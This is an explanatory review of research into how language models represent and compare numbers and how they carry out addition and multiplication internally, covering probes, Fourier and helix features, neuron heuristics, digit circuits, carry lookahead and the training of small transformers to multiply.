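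The last column shows the effect of training the internal representation directly. During fine-tuning, Yuchi and colleagues added the probe's error to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

This raised the average accuracy from 91.61% to 94.83%, which removed 38% of the errors. Llama-2 barely changed and Llama-3.1 became slightly worse. Adding the error of the magnitude probe instead did not help, perhaps because that probe was already very accurate on these questions. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. The gain fits that conclusion, but they changed the representations and the answers in the same training run, and they acknowledge that they never altered a representation while a model was answering.

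They list several other limits. Most findings come from artificial questions with a single wording and only positive exponents, and the probing covers only small models. The questions also leave out units, so the study does not test whether a model can tell that 5 miles is more than 50 metres.

### Why close numbers are harder

People are slower and slightly less accurate at saying which of two digits is larger when the digits are close. Psychologists call this the distance effect. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes the original experiment, in which Moyer and Landauer (1967) tested students at Stanford. The ratio also matters, so 8 and 9 are harder to compare than 2 and 3, although both pairs differ by one.

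A language model that represented magnitude approximately, on a logarithmic scale, would show the same pattern. The numbers 570 and 580 differ by less than 2%, so a typical error of 2.3% in reading either one is enough to reverse their order. The same error would not change the order of 570 and 5,800. In the mixed-notation test, the small models scored at about chance when the two numbers were within roughly 7% of each other, even with five solved examples. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still got 75 to 85% of those pairs right.

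Cacioli found a similar effect with expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B chose the larger quantity 75.2% of the time when the two differed by 5%, and 89.2% of the time when one was three times the other. Mistral did not show a clear effect of ratio.

The distance effect can disappear with ordinary numerals. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports no distance effect when GPT-3 compared two numbers directly, because its confidence was so high, though its confidence did rise with the difference in size when it compared animals. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers that differed in a single digit. It got 6% wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens did and 8% when the hundreds did, so numbers that were further apart were not reliably easier. One would expect this if the model compared digits, because it would only need the first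 digit that differs, such as the tens digit in 121 and 171, and the size of the gap would be irrelevant. Digit comparison is harder with mixed notation and number words, which may be why closeness matters there.

Levy and Geva's error rates also show that the perfect scores on same-notation pairs depend on how the question is asked. In one of Cacioli's tests, which required an answer of A or B, Mistral picked the larger of two ordinary numerals only 50% of the time because it favoured one position. It scored above 97% on another set of questions about ordinary numerals.

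### The "greater than" circuit in GPT-2

Probes show what a hidden state contains, but not how the model uses it to reach an answer. Hanna and colleagues traced that process in GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers. They gave it sentences that broke off partway through a year, like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", then looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next two digits. Here, any number above 32 is valid. On average, the total probability of the valid years exceeded that of the invalid ones by 81.7 percentage points.

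They then searched for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to produce this behaviour. For each component, they replaced the input it received with the input it would receive for a sentence whose start year ended in 01, and left the other paths through the network unchanged. If the component helps rule out years before 32, the replacement should make the model's predictions worse.

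The circuit works in two stages. Each layer's attention is split into parallel units called heads, and seven heads in the middle layers copy the start year to the end of the sentence. The feed-forward parts of the last four layers then raise the probability of later years. In one of those layers, the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly produce this pattern, though no single neuron does. When only the circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the network received the version whose start year ends in 01, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance.

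The hidden states entering the feed-forward layers were neatly arranged by year, but removing the main dimensions of this arrangement hardly affected the predictions. Erasing everything a linear probe could read about the year from the heads' output only reduced the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. A probing study alone would probably have overstated how much the model uses this arrangement to compare years.

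The same circuit handles some other sentences, including one about a range of prices. It also activates when it shouldn't, so GPT-2 still predicts numbers above 32 for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to order numbers, since the feed-forward layers could be looking up which years follow each start year. The task involves producing a number above a given one, which is not quite the same as choosing between two numerals. A much larger model may do either in another way.

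### The case of 9.11 and 9.9

The claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 became a standard example of a chatbot error in 2024. Ni attributes the error to the tokenizer. If it splits the numerals into 9|.|11 and 9|.|9, the model may compare the last tokens and rank 9.11 higher because 11 is larger than 9.

An example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests that tokenization does not fully explain why models misjudge which of two decimals is larger. Qwen2.5-7B compares 9.11 with 9.8 and correctly finds that the whole-number parts are equal. It then compares the decimal parts as if they were whole numbers, and judges .11 larger than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The model made this mistake even though it wrote out its steps and its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so it never received 11 as one token.

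The other evidence comes from *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), which tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This model does group digits in threes, so Ni's explanation should apply to it. It chose 9.11 over 9.8 in a question-and-answer format, and nearly always in a chat format, but answered correctly in a simpler format. It also compared 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25 correctly in both the simple and the question-and-answer formats, although comparing the last tokens would have given the wrong answer each time. Of the other pairs Sandoval tried, only 10.9 and 10.11 produced the error.

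Sandoval corrected the model's comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 by copying the output of one layer's attention heads from the simple format into the question-and-answer format. Copying in the other direction caused the error. This is good evidence that the format changes how the model processes that pair. Sandoval also proposes that even-numbered heads compare numbers while odd-numbered ones do not. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because nothing in a transformer's design gives even-numbered heads a different role, and the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11.

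The training text may be partly responsible, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and section numbers. A model that has learned both this order and the decimal order has to infer from context which one applies, which could make it sensitive to the format of the question.

The error is weak evidence about current frontier models. Kreitner and colleagues found that these models had almost solved sorting, interval and smallest-or-largest tasks, all of which depend on comparison. The test numbers included negatives and decimals, and the differences between numbers ranged from very small to very large.

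## How models add

A language model learns to add during training, and researchers have to reconstruct its method from its hidden states. They have described the method as rotation around circles, a large collection of simple rules, separate circuits for separate digits, and a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit. Almost all the evidence comes from direct answers to sums of numbers below 1,000, mostly in open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters.

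### Numbers on circles

Levy and Geva's digit probes placed the digits 0 to 9 around a circle. The same idea works for whole numbers and for circles with other periods. A circle of period T puts the number a at the point

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

and comes back to its starting point every T steps. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 5, 15 and 95 share a point, so the position gives the last digit. Period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5. On a circle of period 100, the numbers from 0 to 99 go round once, so the position gives a number's approximate size. Researchers call these positions Fourier features, after the mathematical method of splitting a signal into waves with different periods.

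Circles suit addition because adding two numbers adds their angles:

2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a + b)/T

For 36 + 59, the angles in degrees are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 180 | 180 | Odd |
| 5 | 72 | 288 | 360, same as 0 | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216 | 324 | 540, same as 180 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6 | 212.4 | 342 | 95, or close to it |

No row needs a separate carry. A network that stores the cosine and sine of each angle could combine them with the usual identities, where x and y are the two angles:

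cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The circles also complement each other. On the circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 93 or 97. On the circle of period 10, they are 36 degrees apart, so the same error is too small to change the last digit, but 95 and 85 share a point. Combining the approximate value from the first circle with the exact last digit from the second gives 95.

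### Rough size and exact remainders in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen problems right.

The logit lens takes the model's final step, which converts a hidden state into scores for each token, and applies it to the hidden states of earlier layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the resulting predictions were rarely exact but often within 10 of the answer. The same step was also applied to the output of each attention and feed-forward part. For "Put together 15 and 93", most feed-forward parts gave higher scores to numbers near 108, while the one in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers. The strongest short waves in these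 scores had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Adding up just the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to single out 108.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves or the short ones, with a cutoff at a period of about 10, and measured the model's accuracy again.

| Waves removed from | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
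| Feed-forward parts | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The feed-forward parts evidently supply the approximate size. Removing their long waves left the model's answers off by 10, 50 or 100 but with the right last digit. Removing the short waves from attention left the answers off by less than 6. The feed-forward parts also hold some information about the last digit, since removing the short waves from both them and attention did much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

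The model learned its short-period wave features from pre-training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it did not develop these features. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when it was given number embeddings from the pre-trained model.

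The researchers also looked at the errors of models they had not fine-tuned. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 93% of GPT-J's. The researchers suggest that Fourier features explain this, but the pattern only shows that the models got the last digit right. Any method that handles the last digit separately would produce the same pattern.

### The helix and the Clock

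*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the hidden state at a number a is a weighted combination of nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of its angle on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The paper also uses "helix" for the shape made with all four circles.

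To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a problem, a + b, and fitted the nine values to the hidden state at a. They then gave the model a different problem, a′ + b, replaced the hidden state at a′ with the fitted one, and measured how much the model's score for the answer to a + b rose. The table gives the rise for GPT-J at the layer where each replacement worked best.

| Replacement | Rise in score |
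|---|---|
| The real hidden state | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which hidden states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real hidden state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit any ordering of the numbers. Removing the helix from the hidden state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. The helix also worked well for subtracting 23. It did worse than the nine general directions for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so it does not capture everything these models store about a number.

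Kantamneni and Tegmark call the adding procedure the "Clock", a name from earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0, it has four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
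4. The feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Addition in GPT-J depends mostly on a small part of the network. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the heads' total effect, and 11 of the 28 feed-forward layers account for 95% of theirs. About 1% of the neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, are enough to answer 80% of the problems GPT-J normally gets right. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of these neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

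"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not isolate the central operation, in which the model combines two helices into one. It suggests that the model may use the trigonometric identities above. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where a helix for a + b reproduces less of the last token's effect on the answer.

GPT-J's addition errors are better explained by its circular representation of numbers than by a failure to carry. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If missed carries caused the low answers, those answers should be more common when the units digits add up to ten or more, but they were not. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the last step, where the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the correct answer also score highly.

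To see why a model would use circles when a single magnitude direction seems simpler, "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99. The fit was very close (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

### When different models converge

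In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues looked for the same periods in many other systems. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pre-trained model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The peaks also appeared in non-transformer models, in older word embeddings such as GloVe, and in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The count probably has these periods because people write round numbers more often.

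A periodic pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. As a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its embedding, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. For the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit, the probes scored 85.4 on a transformer with 300 million parameters. They scored about 0 on an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10.

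They proved that a peak is necessary for such a probe to work but does not guarantee that it will. A peak means that the average position of numbers ending in 3, for example, differs from that of numbers ending in 4. If the numbers are scattered widely enough around those averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them.

Whether the groups separate depends partly on the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes did no better than chance. The score for the last digit fell to 28.8 when they swapped numbers between passages, and to 45.0 when they allowed only one number per passage. Models seem to learn last digits from both the surrounding words and nearby numbers. The network's design also matters, since the LSTM improved once each layer added to the previous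 hidden state, as a transformer's layers do.

In the models that Fu and colleagues trained only on addition, the probes worked almost perfectly when numbers spanned several tokens but stayed near chance when each number was a single token. Models trained to add in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 having no coprime factors (factors above 1 that share no divisor except 1), unlike 10, which is 2 × 5.

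These findings weaken any argument that relies only on periodic patterns, including part of Zhou and colleagues' argument about models they did not fine-tune. Their filtering experiment and the helix replacements are stronger evidence because both interventions changed the models' answers.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) looked at individual neurons and concluded that models use no coherent algorithm for arithmetic. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B on the four basic operations, with numbers and answers up to 1,000, and report similar findings for Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

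In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the feed-forward parts from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for most of this. Many of them respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to the remainder when the result is divided by a particular number, or to a property of one input, such as 226 being even. No single neuron narrows the answer to 158, but many of them raise its score a little, so it ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

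Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types with an automatic procedure, which found a matching rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers. They defined the types themselves after looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that this could bias the result.

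The knock-out tests are more convincing. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Switching off neurons for several rules that fit the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not fit.

The problems Llama got wrong had slightly more neurons with matching rules, on average, than the ones it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. Pythia already used the same kind of mechanism at the earliest point in training when it could do arithmetic well.

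### Digit circuits and the tracing of 36 + 59

A third account groups the neurons by digit position. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity depends on the calculation in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They studied three-digit additions and subtractions without carries in Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which write a three-digit answer as one token.

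They then copied the activity of one column's neurons from one problem into another. For example, 123 + 456 is 579 and 123 + 562 is 685, so copying the units neurons from the second problem into the first should give 575. In Llama 3 8B, these edits produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. About 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of these circuits, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

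The circuits do not seem to handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues took the activations of the units-digit neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units produce a carry, and copied them into 347 + 231 = 578. The model's output then shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which has both.

Anthropic's researchers used a different method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. *Modular Arithmetic* summarises their result as two separate paths, one that estimates the approximate size of the sum and one that finds its last digit. Because 6 + 9 = 15, the last digit must be 5, so an estimate anywhere in the nineties is enough to give 95. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) explains that the method replaces the model's feed-forward parts with an easier-to-interpret component trained to imitate them, then traces the computation through this substitute.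 The findings therefore depend on how well the substitute matches the original.

### Whether the accounts conflict

| Account | Models | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short waves | GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning; GPT-J and Phi-2 in less detail | Up to 260 |
| Helix and Clock | GPT-J; Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B in less detail | 0 to 99 |
| Bag of heuristics | Llama 3 8B; Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J in less detail | Up to 1,000 |
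| Digit circuits | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B | Three digits, mostly without carries |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36 + 59 |

These findings may largely describe the same computation at different levels. The circles describe what the hidden states contain, the heuristics describe what single neurons respond to, and the digit circuits describe how those neurons group together. For example, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 after division by 5 could be using the circle of period 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons vary with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In a small exploratory check, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and one for even results in the units circuit.

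The two paths in Claude also resemble the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL. If the last digit is exact, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the answer to determine the other digits. A worse estimate gives an answer off by 10, which is GPT-J's most common error.

The missing carry looks harder to reconcile with the Clock, which handles carries by adding angles. But the edit changed only the neurons most sensitive to the units digit. If it left the information on the circle of period 100 unchanged, the tens digit would stay the same too, though neither study tested this.

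The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts disagree about what happens between reading the numbers and producing the answer. In the Clock account, the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. In the bag-of-heuristics account, the model needs no such representation, because each neuron can support its own set of answers directly. The evidence favours the Clock for GPT-J, since a helix for a + b can replace much of what the last token's hidden state contributes. The question is more open for Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some Llama neurons in the heuristics study behave unlike any they found in GPT-J, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method.

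Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama's imperfect accuracy with the reliability of a true algorithm. But a model that adds numbers by adding angles would also make mistakes if the angles were imprecise, so Llama's mistakes do not show whether it uses an algorithm.

### The one-digit lookahead limit

A model that writes one digit per token has to start with the highest digit. In 248 + 357 = 605, that digit depends on the units:

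| Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 8 + 7 = 15 |

In 242 + 357 = 599, the units add up to 9, so there is no carry and the answer starts with 5. If the units added up to 10 or more, the carry would raise the tens total from 9 to 10, which would in turn carry into the hundreds, and the answer would start with 6. A model that used only the hundreds and tens digits could not distinguish these two cases.

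Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models do roughly this. In their rule, the model estimates the carry into a column from the total t of the next column to the right. The carry is one of two values, rounded down:

t/10 or (t + largest possible incoming carry)/10

If both give the same result, the carry is certain; otherwise, the rule picks one at random. In a sum of two numbers, the largest incoming carry is 1, so the random choice is needed only when t is 9.

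This was tested on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time, using 100 three-digit sums of each kind. The table shows how often the models got the first digit right.

| Tens column | Rule | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry from the units | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Above 9 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, carry from the units (as in 248 + 357) | 50% | 77% | 81% |
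| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts them, but both models do clearly better than guessing, so they must have some information about the units. Probe results support this. While the models were writing the first digit, probes recovered the answer's last digit less than 24% of the time, which is poor but above the 10% expected by chance.

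Carries are harder to predict when more numbers are added. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so the next carry is uncertain when the tens digits total 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29. Baeumel and colleagues calculate the rule's expected accuracy by treating every possible column total as equally likely. With random digits, middle totals such as 9 are more common than extreme ones, so the expected accuracy is somewhat lower. The table compares both predictions with the models' accuracy on three-digit numbers when the prompt includes one solved example.

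| Numbers added | Rule, equal totals | Rule, random digits | Gemma, hundreds digit | Mistral, hundreds digit | Gemma, units digit | Mistral, units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 65.7% |

Baeumel and colleagues take the match for the hundreds digit as evidence for the rule, which they describe as an upper bound. Gemma exceeds that bound in every row. The last two columns show that accuracy falls even faster for the units digit than for the hundreds digit, although no carry ever enters the units position. Limited lookahead therefore cannot be the main reason these models fail at longer sums.

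Llama 3 8B writes three digits per token, and it got every three-digit sum right when the tens digits added up to 9. With six-digit numbers, it has to write the first three digits before the last three, and the same weakness appears at the boundary between the two groups. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so the thousands digit depends on whether there is a carry from the tens. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such cases. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models. The frontier models that Kreitner and colleagues tested added well, so they may be able to look further ahead.

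## Why multiplication is harder than addition

When a model adds two numbers, each column needs only one pair of digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Two four-digit numbers give 16 pairs, and the carries can be much larger than 1, reaching 35 in 9999 × 9999.

### Partial products and carries

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. In 47 × 36, a₀ = 7 and a₁ = 4, while b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 3. Multiplying one digit from each number gives a partial product, aᵢbⱼ, which belongs in column i + j. For example, 4 × 3 stands for 40 × 30 = 1,200, so its 12 goes in column 2, the hundreds. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation for column k in this way:

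column total = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from column k − 1

output digit = column total mod 10

carry to the next column = column total / 10, rounded down

For 47 × 36, the columns are:

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Column total | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
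| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying 47 by 36 gives 1692. Before carrying, only the tens column has two partial products. When both numbers have four digits, the eight columns of the answer have 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 partial products, counting from the units.

Carries also make each digit depend on every column to its right, so the highest digit depends on all 16 partial products. But the columns furthest to the right rarely affect it, and a rough estimate of the answer is usually enough to get it right. The units digit is easy because it needs only one product. For a middle digit, a rough estimate is not precise enough, and the exact calculation needs most of the partial products.

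Carries alone can make the inner digits of a product harder to learn. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) trained transformers to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit, so each column had at most one partial product. The models still learned the first and last digits of the answer faster than the ones in between.

Models seem to have more trouble adding the partial products than working out each one. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), very small models wrote out their working and still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, one model correctly worked out 900 × 40 = 36,000, 80 × 40 = 3,200 and the other products it needed. The models mostly went wrong on the last line, where they had to add as many as nine numbers in one step. The larger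 models that Baeumel and colleagues tested also struggled to add several numbers at once.

### Learning from working that gradually disappears

Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. It read and wrote each number with the units digit first. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the complete products. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

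The same two-layer network got all 1,000 test problems right when its training data initially included the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48, 360 and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. The trained model answers directly and does the intermediate steps in its hidden states.

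*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced this training method. An earlier method with the same aim, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%.

Bai and colleagues then found that each attention head in the successful network's first layer picks out a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair in the hidden state of the current token. At b₂, for example, one head picks out a₁ and b₁ and another picks out a₀ and b₂. The products of both pairs belong in the hundreds column. When the model later writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer look up this stored information instead of going back to all the original digits.

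Each attention head outputs a weighted sum of the vectors that represent the two digits, which Bai and colleagues describe as caching partial products. That sum can identify the pair, but later parts of the network still have to turn it into a product.

Two tests support their account. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, the successful network's scores for the middle output digits responded to all the input digits they should depend on, while the other network's did not. Linear probes also recovered the column totals much more accurately from the successful network. However, they inferred the cache itself from the heads' attention patterns and did not test whether altering the stored information changed the answer.

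### The middle digits that training misses

The network with ordinary training quickly learned the units, the tens and the highest digit, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the highest. After that, almost all its remaining error came from those four, so training was adjusting the network mainly to reduce that error, but the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had settled on a partial solution that does not use some of the digits it needs, and that small adjustments could not turn this into a full solution.

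To test this explanation, they gave the network an additional training target. While it wrote each digit, two heads in the second layer also had to provide enough information for a linear probe to predict the column total:

total loss = language-model loss + λ × error in the predicted column totals

The constant λ sets how much the second part counts. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards.

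This shows that the original network was large enough for the task and that ordinary training failed to find a solution. It is less clear that distance between digits was the obstacle, because the extra loss supplies the correct intermediate result for every column, which could help with any part of the calculation, including adding and carrying. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to multiplication.

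### Wei's "mirage"

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that output digits depend on distant input digits because the numbers are written in a single line and a network processes them in a fixed number of steps. Wei rejects this long-range dependency as the reason multiplication is hard. In school multiplication, each step involves only a few neighbouring digits and a carry. Wei calls such a dependency a mirage if a different layout and architecture remove it and also lead to simpler rules that work on longer inputs.

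Wei's alternative uses binary numbers, places each partial product aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j of a grid, and then applies the same rule repeatedly. At each step, values outside the first column move diagonally towards it. Each cell in the first column keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below.

Take 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary. All four partial products are 1, and the first column changes as follows, with the units on the left:

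1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 2, 1, 0 → 1, 0, 2, 0 → 1, 0, 0, 1

The first step brings in the values from the second column. In the next two steps, each 2 becomes 0 and carries a 1 to the next cell. The result is 1001, which is 9 in binary. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on the cells next to it.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that updates every cell from its immediate neighbours, to learn this rule. It has 321 parameters and trained for 15 seconds on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then solved every test problem, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits and products of up to 2,467 decimal digits. Wei tested 50 pairs of numbers at each of the longer lengths.

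On the same grid, a transformer with 6,625 parameters learned to predict a single step perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero when Wei applied it repeatedly to grids larger than those in training. Two versions with added information about each cell's position also failed, as did Mamba, a network that processes its input as a sequence. Wei attributes the transformer's failure to attention, which spreads its weights over the whole grid, so weights learned on small grids do not carry over to large ones.

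The grid alone is therefore not enough. The automaton's design also matched the local rule, and its input and training made the task much easier. The grid already contained every partial product in the right place, and the input marked each value as even or odd, which makes carries easier to detect. Training also provided the correct next state at random points in the calculation, which is closer to learning from complete written working than from questions and answers.

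The automaton could also use far more steps, taking 4,106 to multiply 4,096-bit numbers, while Bai's transformer had two layers to prepare each digit. The comparison shows that these small transformers could not reliably repeat a learned rule on larger grids, which is a different failure from being unable to learn four-digit products.

I think Bai and Wei are both partly right, because they use "dependency" differently. In multiplication, changing one input digit can change an output digit many columns away, however the numbers are laid out. But a method that passes information along step by step doesn't need to collect it all at once. Wei accepts that the difficulty is real for a transformer that reads the numbers as a sequence of digits.

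### Changing only the format

A transformer can also learn multiplication much better from ordinary training if the digits are separated by spaces. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits. The models gave the product directly, starting with the most significant digit. The model trained without spaces got 1% of the products right, while three runs with spaces reached 78%, 80% and 89%.

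The spaces move the digits further apart, so distance in the text cannot be the whole problem. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because the model predicts each digit from the hidden state at the space before it, and that state does not also have to represent a digit. To see what the state contains, they swapped it between problems in which a column had the same partial-product sum but a different carry. In one middle column, swapping it after the fifth of the six layers made the model predict the digit that matched the new carry in up to 84% of cases.

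The experiments so far have not tested why the spaces work. The spaces add tokens, which also give the model more computation, and the version without spaces was run only once. Even with spaces, the model learned the middle digits last, and almost all its remaining errors were off by one.

Other results show that ordinary training can exceed Bai's figure of less than 1%. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, GPT-2 Small reached 29% accuracy on four-digit multiplication without writing out intermediate steps. Wei cites a 2024 study that raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining techniques such as reversing the answer's digits, adding layers and starting with shorter problems.

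### What complexity theory says

Multiplication is harder than addition in a precise sense defined by complexity theory, which models a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. An operation is easier in this sense if the depth can stay fixed as the numbers get longer, while the number of gates grows no faster than some power of their length.

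Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can add numbers using only AND, OR and NOT gates. To multiply, they also need majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Circuits with these gates are called threshold circuits, and the problems they can solve within the same limits on depth and size make up the class TC⁰.

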